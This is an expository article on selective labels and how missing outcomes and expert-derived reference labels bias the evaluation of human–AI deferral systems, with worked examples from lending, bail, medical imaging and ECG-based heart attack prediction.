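# Selective labels and the counterfactual evaluation of human–AI deferral systems

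## How deferral systems are scored and which facts the records lack

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model decides some cases by itself and passes the rest to a human expert. Large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen what remains. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement in online payments, where a model handles most of the day's purchases and fraud analysts look only at a small fraction, perhaps 5 per cent, of the hardest ones.

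Deferral differs from advice in that a rule assigns each case to either a person or a machine, and that party then decides alone. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of mixed human and machine systems, distinguishes this arrangement from those in which a person reviews every machine prediction, or in which person and machine correct each other over several rounds. The difference matters for measurement because often only one of the two parties ever decides a given case.

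People and models tend to err on different cases, so a deferral system that divides cases well between them could outperform either alone. Developers usually use historical records, such as bail hearings, loan files, or scans with their reports, to test whether a particular system does. Institutions kept these records to run courts, banks and hospitals, and the records lack facts that the comparison needs. They contain outcomes only for the decisions people actually made, and the answers recorded as correct often come from the same experts whose accuracy is in doubt. The term "selective labels" refers to data in which a past decision determined whether anyone observed the outcome.

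Accuracy on historical data can be a poor guide to performance in use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites external evaluations of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital patients. It only advises clinicians, but in a deferral system such mistakes would be harder to catch because nobody reviews the cases the model keeps.

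### The expected score

Write X for the recorded features of a case: in lending, say, an applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The model is a function f that turns X into a decision, f(X). The expert is a function h of X and of some further information Z, which the expert has and the model lacks, such as an impression from an interview. The deferral rule g(X) equals 1 when the system passes the case to the expert and 0 when the model decides. This is the notation of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*. (Mozannar and Sontag use h for the model and r for the rule, which can trip up anyone moving between the two papers.) If s(d, Y) is the score that a decision d earns when the truth is Y, the expected score of the system is

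E[(1 − g(X)) · s(f(X), Y) + g(X) · s(h(X, Z), Y)]

where E denotes the average over all cases. For any single case one of the two terms is zero, so the system earns the score of whoever decided. If s is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives the system's accuracy. Other choices of s can make a missed cancer cost more than a false alarm, or subtract something for the expert's time. Coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself, is the average of 1 − g(X).

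For example, Mozannar and Sontag ran an experiment on small photographs that each had about fifty labels from crowd workers. They simulated a typical worker by drawing at random from each picture's labels, and this worker was right 95.2 per cent of the time. Their deferral system assigned 51.7 per cent of the pictures to the model, which was right on 99.2 per cent of them, and the system as a whole was right on 96.3 per cent of all the pictures. These figures imply that the worker was about 93 per cent accurate on the deferred pictures and about 97 per cent accurate on the rest. The system was therefore about one percentage point more accurate than the worker alone, while sending the worker the pictures that people find harder.

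Three separate questions are in play here. How good is the expert, over all cases? How good is the model, over all cases? And what does deferral add to either of them working alone? Subtracting the expert's average score from the system's gives

E[(1 − g(X)) · (s(f(X), Y) − s(h(X, Z), Y))]

and subtracting the model's gives

E[g(X) · (s(h(X, Z), Y) − s(f(X), Y))].

The gain over the expert thus depends entirely on the cases the model keeps. Calculating it requires the expert's score on those cases, which the expert never sees once the system is running. A study could therefore measure the expert perfectly on every deferred case without establishing whether the institution would have done better to leave everything to the expert. The gain over the model depends entirely on the deferred cases, and calculating it requires the model's score there. Neither gain is guaranteed. In the photograph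 experiment, a simpler method estimated the model's confidence and the worker's separately, then picked the higher. It kept 79.5 per cent of the pictures and scored 95.1 per cent overall, no better than the worker alone.

### How developers train deferral systems

Older work on models that abstain, which goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, applied a fixed penalty to every abstention. A model trained this way abstains on whatever it is unsure about. Madras and colleagues pointed out that this ignores who receives the case. They gave the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the expert's error on the case and trains the prediction and the deferral rule together. They proved that the older approach is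 the special case in which the expert's expected error is the same for every input.

Mozannar and Sontag then showed that, when all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right, given X, as the most likely label. To learn this rule, they added a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier. Training always raises the output for the true label, but raises the "defer" output only on cases where the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned rule matches the best one.

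All of this requires training cases that each include the recorded features, the true label and the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledged that collecting expert decisions on a whole dataset may cost too much. They suggested using a smaller, fully labelled portion to predict where the expert would err on the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this works only if the labelled portion resembles the remainder. In fraud detection it does not, because analysts see the purchases on which the model was least confident. An institution also cannot simply retrain a deferral system on that system's own logs, because they contain no expert decisions on the cases the model did not defer.

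Several generations of deferral methods have kept this requirement. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's reliability change over time. This is reasonable, since the paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent late in the morning. But the method's training data still consist of a true label and an expert decision for every case at every time step.

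Researchers have mostly met the requirement by simulating the expert. Madras and colleagues used "semi-synthetic" data because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts for photographs, tweets and chest X-rays. Mou and colleagues also simulated theirs, in one case following the accuracy curves of real annotators. The accuracies in these papers are good evidence that the training methods work when no data are missing, but much weaker evidence about a court or a bank, where a lot of data are missing.

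### Four facts that real records may lack

Bail is the standard example of a missing outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the record has no such outcome for defendants in jail. Medicine has the same gap. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram in the ten years after researchers recorded their features, and nobody knows what a mammogram would have found in the other half.

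Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlender that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. Repayment data showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that the officers had made but the model would have refused. There were no repayment data for applicants the officers had refused, even if the model would have approved them. These records can support a claim that officers lend too freely, but they cannot show whether officers turn away good borrowers.

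Records can also lack the expert's decision on cases the model handled. In content moderation, for example, when an algorithm removes a post, no moderator rules on it, so the log cannot show whether a moderator would have left it up. D'Amour notes that human decisions in general, unlike a model's, cannot be backtested. A platform cannot go back and find out what a moderator would have decided last year. It can show the post to a moderator now, but this produces a new judgement, made outside the ordinary workflow, and it takes time. A fraud team hired to review 5 per cent of purchases, for instance, does not have time to review the other 95 per cent.

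The reverse gap, the model's decision on cases that went to the expert, is usually the easiest to fill. Suppose a lender's system refers an application to a loan officer and stores no decision from the model. If the lender has kept the application and the version of the model then in use, it can run the model again to get the decision. But Leitão and colleagues note that joint training lets the model specialise in the cases it keeps, to the point where it is useless on the cases it would normally defer. Scoring such a model on deferred applications shows how that model performs on them, but it is a poor guide to what a lender could achieve with a model trained on all applications.

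Finally, the record may lack a reference label, the answer against which evaluators score both parties, that is independent of the experts. This problem is common in medical evaluations. CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays that deferral researchers often use, takes its training labels automatically from radiologists' reports. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays and scans, found that 33 of 44 studies used a human reading of the same image as the reference, and only eight used a reference independent of the image. When the label comes from a radiologist, another radiologist may score well partly because the two share reading habits, including mistakes.

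### The vocabulary of missing outcomes

Several ideas from causal inference make it easier to state what an evaluation has to assume. Lending serves as the example throughout.

A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. A loan applicant has two potential outcomes, one if the lender approves the loan and one if it refuses. Nobody can default on a loan they never received, so the outcome of interest is the one under approval, written Y(approve). The records show Y(approve) only for people who got a loan. Using this notation means assuming that Y(approve) is the same whether a loan officer or a model approved the loan, and that it does not depend on what the lender decided about other people. If borrowers try harder to repay an officer they have met in person, the first assumption fails, and outcomes from the officers'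 loans no longer predict outcomes from the model's.

The propensity of a decision is the probability that the past decision-maker made it in a case with given recorded features. If loan officers approved 80 per cent of applicants with a steady job and no earlier default, the propensity of approval for such applicants is 0.8. Overlap, also known as positivity, is the condition that every kind of case had some chance of each decision. A lender that always refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy violates this condition, and no reweighting of the records can then show how such applicants would have repaid. Overlap also fails when experts all make the same decision on a kind of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes adding labels where experts decide consistently and there is reason to think that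 the consistency comes from expertise. This recovers what the experts seem to know, but it assumes that their consistent decisions are correct.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among cases with the same recorded features, past decisions were unrelated to the potential outcomes. If two applicants had identical files and a loan officer approved only one, the approved applicant would have been no more likely to repay than the refused one. The assumption can fail when the expert used information missing from the record, known as unobservables. For example, an officer may have refused an applicant because of evasive answers that were not recorded. Balachandar and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor orders a test after seeing that a patient is in pain, but the pain is not recorded. Tested and untested patients then differ in risk even when their records look the same.

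Analysts can roughly check overlap by counting approvals and refusals among similar applicants, but they can't check unconfoundedness without the missing outcomes. One of the main reasons to defer a case to a person is that the person may have information the model lacks, the Z in h(X, Z). If that information also guided past decisions about whom to release, test or lend to, it undermines unconfoundedness, the assumption that would let an analyst fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases. The stronger this reason for deferral is, the less an evaluator should trust a correction based only on recorded features.

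### Where the problem comes from

Researchers in other fields encountered these gaps long before anyone trained a deferral system. In diagnostic medicine, the definitive test for a disease is often costly or invasive, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose first test suggested disease. For example, doctors who use the prostate-specific antigen blood test recommend a biopsy only to men above some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so researchers have little information about cancer in men below it. Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting distortion work-up bias in 1978. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in 1983 and offered a correction.

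Their correction uses the patients who had the definitive check to estimate how often the disease is present at each test result, applies those rates to everyone with the same result, and computes the test's accuracy from the completed table. It assumes unconfoundedness and overlap, which here requires that at least some of the patients who tested negative had the definitive check. Even when both assumptions hold, there can be too little data. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that such methods perform poorly when there are few false negatives.

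Many investigators long overlooked verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognized verification bias in 26 per cent of them. Another review found the bias in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major journals. The problem also affects studies of medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies of AI in mammography, names verification bias as the main limitation because only seven of the studies linked women with a negative screen to a cancer registry. In *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, a study of prostate scans, the investigators assumed that patients with a negative scan and no biopsy were free of significant cancer, and described this as a common limitation of work in the area.

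Lenders face the same problem. They build credit scores from the repayment records of applicants they accepted, then apply the scores to all applicants. Reject inference techniques assign labels to the rejected applicants so that the model can learn from them too (Kozodoi, 2019, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*). The results have been underwhelming. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a new version of the technique and still concluded that it had only modest potential to improve scores. They thought that correcting a scoring model's evaluation was much more promising than correcting its training.

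Economists addressed this problem with a model that James Heckman published in the 1970s. It has two equations. One determines whether a case enters the data, from recorded features plus an unrecorded term u. The other determines the outcome, from recorded features plus an unrecorded term Z. The two terms can be correlated, as they are when a loan officer acts on unrecorded information that also predicts default. An analyst can estimate that correlation and remove its effect. However, the method assumes that u and Z follow a joint normal distribution, and without further constraints the estimate depends on that assumption. Balachandar and colleagues prove that Heckman's model is a special case of a general model of selective labels in which both the decision to test and the test result depend on unobservables. They also note that models of this type are harder to fit when the outcome is yes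 or no, as it is in most settings where people propose deferral.

The term "selective labels" comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who in 2017 brought the problem into machine learning as one of comparing a model with the human decision-makers who had produced its data. They assumed that there were unobservables and designed a method of comparison, called contraction, to work despite them by using differences between decision-makers. In the same year, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer for data with a true label on every case. Five years later, Leitão and colleagues still listed selective labels among the problems that learning to defer could not handle, because the method needs true labels to judge the human decision-makers.

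## What missing outcomes do to measured accuracy

Missing outcomes can make a useful deferral system look useless. They can also make an expert look much worse than a model when the two are about equally good. An invented example shows both effects.

### A loan officer, a model and 1,000 applicants

A loan officer approves 600 of 1,000 applications, and 540 of those borrowers repay. Of the 400 refused applicants, 200 would have repaid, but the lender never learns this. The lender then runs a model on the same applications. The model would refuse 50 of the approved applicants, 35 of whom repaid, and approve 150 of the refused applicants, 90 of whom would have repaid. The officer and the model agree on the other 800.

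A deferral system combines the two. It sends the officer the 50 applicants whom only the officer would approve and 50 of the 150 whom only the model would approve. Just 15 of the second 50 would have repaid. The model decides everything else, so it approves the other 100 applicants the officer had refused, and 75 of them would have repaid. Suppose the evaluator has everyone's decisions and the repayment data on approved loans, but no recorded features of the applicants.

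| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Officer | Model | Deferral system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 550 | 505 | approves | approves | approves |
| Only the officer approves | 50 | 35 | approves | refuses | approves (officer decides) |
| Only the model approves, deferred | 50 | 15, unseen | refuses | approves | refuses (officer decides) |
| Only the model approves, not deferred | 100 | 75, unseen | refuses | approves | approves (model decides) |
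| Both refuse | 250 | 110, unseen | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Someone who knew all 1,000 outcomes could count the correct decisions. The officer is right about 540 approvals and 200 refusals, or 74 per cent of applicants. Row by row, the model is right about 505 + 15 + 15 + 75 + 140 = 750 applicants, or 75 per cent, and the deferral system is right about 505 + 35 + 35 + 75 + 140 = 790, or 79 per cent. The deferral system is therefore five percentage points more accurate than the officer alone and four points more accurate than the model alone.

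The evaluator, however, has outcomes only for the 600 approved applicants. The officer is right about 540 of them, or 90.0 per cent. The model is right about 520, or 86.7 per cent, made up of the 505 good borrowers it would also have approved and the 15 defaulters it would have refused. The deferral system makes the same decision as the officer on all 600, so it also scores 90.0 per cent.

A common adjustment fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features. If no features are recorded, the evaluator applies the 90 per cent repayment rate to every refused applicant. The officer then gets credit for only 40 correct refusals, and 580 correct decisions in all. The model gets 680: 520 from the approved applicants, 135 from the 150 refused applicants it would approve, and 25 from the 250 it would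 also refuse. The deferral system gets 660: 540 from the approved applicants, 90 from the 100 refused applicants it would approve, and 30 from the 300 it would also refuse.

| Accuracy, per cent | Approved applicants only | Refused assumed to repay like approved | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 90.0 | 58 | 74 |
| Model | 86.7 | 68 | 75 |
| Deferral system | 90.0 | 66 | 79 |

The deferral system's whole gain over the officer comes from the 100 applicants whom the officer refused and the model approves. The model is correct on 75 of them and the officer on 25, a difference of 50 correct decisions in 1,000. None of these applicants has a recorded outcome, so the officer and the deferral system would tie at 90.0 per cent on the observed cases even if all 100 went on to default. The model alone also scores below the officer on the observed cases, although it is slightly better overall.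 Like the model in D'Amour's microlender example, it gets no credit for finding good borrowers who were turned away.

The adjustment counts those 100 applicants, but it ranks the model above the deferral system. The officer had turned away much riskier people than average, so assuming that 90 per cent of them would repay lowers the officer's measured accuracy by 16 points. The deferral system refuses fewer of the 400 and loses 13 points, and the model refuses the fewest and loses seven. A lender who believed these figures would let the model decide every application, and accuracy would fall from 79 to 75 per cent.

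An evaluator could refine the adjustment by using the model's decision as a feature. Among approved applicants, 91.8 per cent of those the model would also approve repaid, compared with 70 per cent of those it would refuse. Applying these two rates to the refused applicants gives an estimated accuracy of 62.7 per cent for the officer, 73.3 per cent for the model and 71.1 per cent for the deferral system. All three estimates are closer to the true values, but the model still ranks first.

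Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, warn against the same adjustment in bail cases, because judges may act on information missing from the data. But experts' unrecorded reasons can also be worthless. They also cite evidence that Louisiana judges give sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team loses unexpectedly. If a loan officer's refusals varied only with such irrelevant factors, refused applicants would repay as often as approved ones with the same file, and the adjustment would be right. When the officer has good private information, the adjustment penalises the officer, and the penalty grows with the quality of that information.

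### Which way the bias runs

Take all cases with the same recorded features. Let π be the share whose outcome someone observed, p₁ the rate of the outcome among them, and p₀ the rate among the rest. The true rate is πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀. An evaluator who uses p₁ for everyone therefore overstates it by

(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀).

In the loan example this is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 16 percentage points. The direction of the bias depends on how selection relates to risk, given the recorded features. Approved loans make applicants as a whole look too safe because loan officers pick people who seem likely to repay, while test results make patients as a whole look too sick because doctors test people who seem ill. The size of the bias depends on how many outcomes are missing and how much the decision-makers knew beyond the record. When they knew more than was recorded, the data may support only a range of values,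 as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds for some ways of scoring decisions.

If selection depends only on the recorded features, p₁ equals p₀ and the bias disappears, however strong the selection. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, derives this result for medical prediction. The bias returns when doctors order a test because of signs of disease that the model leaves out. In intensive care, for example, they measure blood lactate when they suspect sepsis or failing circulation. Filling in the missing lactate values from tested patients with otherwise similar records leaves the full bias in the model that uses those values.

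Errors in estimated risk bias the comparison between the human and the model. If repayment is overstated, whoever approves more of the applicants with unknown outcomes looks more accurate, which is why the model came out ahead in the loan example. Overstating disease similarly favours whoever would have flagged more of the untested patients. If the expert sent only the patients who seemed most ill for testing, using their results to estimate disease in the untested patients would make the expert appear to have missed many cases.

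Measured accuracy can be wrong even when the estimated risks are right, because selection changes the mix of easy and hard cases. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model that knew every patient's exact probability of disease and was right 75 per cent of the time. When the outcomes of hard cases were more likely to be observed, its accuracy on the observed cases fell to 63 per cent. When those of easy cases were more likely to be observed, it rose to 85 per cent. The predicted probabilities still matched the observed rates in both simulations, and reweighting the cases by their known chance of being observed brought the accuracy back to 75 per cent.

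The same study showed how this could mislead a hospital. Its models predicted the results of three common blood tests, so that an alert could discourage doctors from ordering tests with predictable results. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with an abnormal result than to one with a normal result, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a simulated deployment, doctors stopped ordering the predictable tests, so only the hard cases still had results. The observed AUC fell short of the true value by up to 20 per cent, although the models had not changed. A deferral system's model would also look worse than it is if operators checked outcomes only for deferred cases.

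Which party benefits also depends on the measure. In the loan example, accuracy on the observed cases favors the officer. Kragh and Karstoft (2021), in *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, describe how AUC can put the person choosing the cases at a disadvantage. In fertility clinics, a pregnancy outcome exists only for embryos that an embryologist chose to transfer. They simulated two equally good raters, each with an AUC of 0.76, and let one of them choose the embryos. Among the chosen embryos, the rater who chose them had an AUC of 0.59 and the other had 0.74. The chooser had given all these embryos high scores, so those scores did little to distinguish good embryos from bad ones. The gap shrank as the raters' scores became more correlated, and at a correlation of 0.95 the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.61. Kragh and Karstoft name three AI studies that claimed statistically significant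 superiority over embryologists on retrospective data without mentioning this bias.

Missing outcomes can bias sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, giving the definitive test only to patients with a positive first test overstates the first test's sensitivity and understates its specificity. The loan officer is an extreme case. Among the observed loans, the officer approved every applicant who would repay and refused none who would default. Over all 1,000 applicants, the officer approved 73 per cent of those who would repay and refused 77 per cent of those who would default.

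### When a biased decision-maker produces the data

Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more a model trained on those decisions favours that group. They call this bias reversal. People often expect such a model to copy the prejudice instead.

Imagine loan applicants from one group whose files look identical. By interviewing them, the officer can tell that a third have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, a third 70 per cent and a third 50 per cent. A fair officer approves anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance, and 80 per cent of the approved applicants repay. A prejudiced officer requires at least a 90 per cent chance from this group, so 90 per cent of those approved repay. A model trained on the prejudiced officer's approved applicants predicts a 90 per cent chance for everyone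 in the group with such a file. If the lender follows that model, the earlier prejudice against the group makes the lender more willing to lend to them.

The prediction has also moved further from the group's true average of 70 per cent, increasing the model's error from 10 to 20 points. An evaluator who fills in missing outcomes this way makes the same mistake. The people the prejudiced officer refused would have repaid 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator assumes 90 per cent. The officer was wrong to refuse many of them, but the adjustment exaggerates how many.

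Rambachan and Roth's result requires that outcomes exist only for the people selected, and that the decision-maker hold one group to a different standard and use information that the record lacks. The training label also matters, because the model inherits the officer's prejudice under some labels. If developers train the model to predict the officer's decision, the figure for the group in the example falls from 67 to 33 per cent when the officer becomes prejudiced. If they count every refused applicant as a defaulter, it falls from 53 to 30 per cent.

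In medical records, a patient who was never tested for a disease often looks the same as one who does not have it, so untested patients are easily counted as disease-free. A study of chronic kidney disease, *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), compared an uncorrected model's predictions with an estimate of risk that allowed for uneven diagnosis. The ratio of actual to predicted cases was 1.13 in people with diabetes and 1.55 in people without it, so the model understated risk in both groups, and by more in people without diabetes.

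Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They hid the officer's stated reason for each stop from the model and deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. In this setting, more biased officers search more African Americans, including more who are low-risk, so bias adds data on the group. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained on the decision to search, or on records that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there.

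The simulation illustrates the mechanism but cannot show how often real police data behave this way. The theory assumes that officers honestly record what they find, and that each person's race is available to the model or can be inferred from other features. Without that information, the effect can be in either direction. A lender or employer also does not always gain from the reversal. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm does better with a bias-reversing model when the human treats the disadvantaged group leniently, but past some level of prejudice it does better with a model that inherits the bias.

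### Predicting heart attacks from ECGs

Selective testing can also reverse a model's ranking of patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack. Doctors can confirm blocked arteries only by catheterisation, an invasive procedure, and they choose which patients undergo it.

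Schubert and colleagues used records from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. In 2,437 visits the patient had catheterisation within ten days, and in 65,854 the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients the models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no record of the state of their arteries, so the study used major cardiovascular events within 30 days as the outcome instead. These events followed 12.7 per cent of the untested visits. For these patients the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing, because patients whom the models ranked as safer tended to have more events.

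The proposed explanation is that some disease does not show up on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets catheterised only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have a high rate of disease that the ECG cannot show, and the model learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of high risk. Untested patients with normal ECGs mostly lacked those other warning signs, so the model overestimates their risk.

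The study demonstrates this reversal in a simulation. In one version, 70 per cent of disease cases were invisible on the ECG, but most of these caused symptoms that the doctor could see and the model could not. Doctors tested 90 per cent of patients with symptoms. Of those without symptoms, they tested 5 per cent when the ECG looked most normal and 90 per cent when it looked most abnormal. These settings imply that, among tested patients, 75 per cent of those with the most normal ECGs had the disease, compared with 56 per cent of those with the most abnormal. Among untested patients, the rates were 14 per cent for the most normal ECGs and 56 per cent for the most abnormal. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore rank the untested patients backwards. In the simulation, its AUC among untested patients was 0.38.

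Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone left the AUC unchanged. Weights that also used symptoms raised it to 0.638, but a hospital could calculate them only if it had recorded whatever prompted the doctors to test. Training on only the disease that shows on an ECG also gave an AUC of 0.638, but requires labels that separate the types of disease.

A second set of real data, 19,955 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, contained such labels. All of these patients had undergone an X-ray examination of their coronary arteries. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of disease and applied the models to the untested patients from the first hospital. The model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. The rate of events was 34.3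 per cent in the tenth of patients whom the angina model scored lowest and 5.7 per cent in the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all the types together had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing.

These results fit the explanation well, but they do not measure how much disease the models missed. The records do not show whether the untested patients' arteries were blocked. Some blocked arteries cause no event within 30 days, and some events have other causes. The main comparison also changed both the patients and the outcome. When Schubert and colleagues used 30-day events for both groups, the angina model scored 0.402 among catheterised patients and 0.310 among untested ones. The model ranked even the tested patients backwards, so some of its reversal may come from the change of hospital or outcome.

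### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger sample reduces random error but does not change the bias (1 − π)(p₁ − p₀). With 600 approved loans, the standard error of the officer's 90 per cent accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points, and with 60,000 it would be about 0.12 points. The evaluator would then be very sure that the officer and the deferral system perform equally well on approved applicants, but would know no more about the refused ones. If 360 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, rather than 200, the lender's records would be identical, so the evaluator could not distinguish the two cases however many more approved loans were added. In the ECG simulation, Schubert and colleagues calculated the models' scores from exact probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data on tested patients, and the reversal still appeared.

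Models that perform similarly on observed cases can also differ widely on the others. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they could have recovered, for example because doctors withdrew life support. On the 1,068 patients with a usable outcome, two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, Shen and colleagues compared the models' predicted chances of recovery with estimates from a panel of doctors. One model's predictions differed from the doctors' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by five.

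The doctors' estimates are opinions, so we cannot tell from this comparison which model is right. The model closer to the doctors also gave low chances of recovery to many patients who recovered, and its probabilities were much less accurate on the known outcomes. Still, anyone who compared the two models by AUC would have thought them interchangeable, and adding more patients with known outcomes would only have strengthened that impression.

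Even a small number of outcomes for the kind of case that past decisions left out can be informative. Kozodoi had records from the German lender Kreditech, which had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047. The lender had also granted loans to 1,967 people without scoring them first, including some it would normally have rejected. They defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted applicants. If these people were typical of everyone who applied, rejected applicants would have defaulted a little over three times as often as accepted ones, which no one could have estimated from the 39,579 ordinary loans alone.

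## Reference labels made by the experts being scored

Whether a borrower repaid a loan is a recorded fact, independent of what the loan officer or the model thought of the application. Many datasets have no such independent check, and the label treated as correct is a radiologist's reading, a panel's vote, or a proxy such as the cost of a patient's care or a new arrest. Every case may have such a label, but the label can be wrong, often on the same cases as the expert.

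### How shared errors change the scores

Suppose an expert, a model and the reference label used to score them are each correct on 90 per cent of yes/no questions. An answer matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong. If the expert's and the model's errors are each independent of the reference's, each matches the reference on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. Both score eight points below their true accuracy, but neither has an advantage.

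Now suppose the reference shares half the expert's errors. In 100 cases, the expert and the reference are each wrong on ten, and five of those cases are the same. They disagree on the other ten, five where only the expert is wrong and five where only the reference is wrong, so the expert scores 90 per cent. The model still scores 82 per cent. If the reference is the expert's own reading, the expert scores 100 per cent and the model 82 per cent, although they are equally accurate.

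In general, if a party is wrong on a share e of cases, the reference on a share r, and both at once on a share c, the party's measured accuracy is

1 − e − r + 2c.

Each percentage point of shared error therefore adds two points to the score. A panel vote also raises the score of an expert who sits on the panel. If three independent readers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Each of them agrees with that vote on 91.0 per cent of cases, while an equally accurate outsider, human or machine, agrees with it on 87.8 per cent.

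Models can also share the reference's errors, because developers usually train them on labels from the same source. If radiologists consistently overlook a faint type of fracture, a model trained on their reports learns to classify it as normal, and the evaluation counts that as correct. Slips from fatigue or haste follow no pattern in the image, so the model cannot learn them, and a reference that contains the expert's own slips favours only the expert.

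### Why the deferral rule sends too many cases to the expert

Labels also determine what a deferral system learns. Mozannar and Sontag train a system to defer where the expert is right, and they count the expert as right if the expert's answer matches the recorded label. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses the same test. If an expert makes the same errors as the labels, the system therefore learns to send that expert cases that the model would handle better.

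In a hypothetical example, half of all cases are easy for the model and half are hard. The model gets 95 per cent of the easy cases right and 80 per cent of the hard ones, while the expert gets 90 per cent of each right. The best rule leaves the easy cases to the model and sends the hard ones to the expert. The table compares the true accuracies with scores against two references, each 90 per cent accurate on each half. The model's errors are independent of those in both references.

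| Accuracy, per cent | Truth | Independent reference | Reference sharing half the expert's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, easy cases | 95 | 86 | 86 |
| Model, hard cases | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Expert, either half | 90 | 82 | 90 |
| Best deferral system, all cases | 92.5 | 84 | 88 |

With the independent reference, the rule still divides the cases correctly, and the gain over the expert shrinks only from 2.5 points to 2. With the shared errors, the expert appears better on both halves, so the rule defers everything. Coverage falls from 50 per cent to zero and true accuracy from 92.5 to 90 per cent. A test on the same labels would also favour deferring everything, because the expert alone scores 90 per cent on them and the better system 88. Even a perfect model would score only 90 per cent on these labels, no better than the expert.

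Recent experiments with noisy labels mostly leave out this danger. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) randomly flips some of the labels that train the model, but uses clean labels to train the deferral rule and to test. In simulations for *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), experts match the noisy label whenever a case falls in their area of knowledge. They share the label's errors by construction, so their accuracy against that label cannot reveal any harm. Ramgolam and colleagues fill in missing expert decisions by learning an expert's habits from a few examples. Wherever their method predicts that the expert would be right, it copies the recorded label, which it assumes is true for every case.

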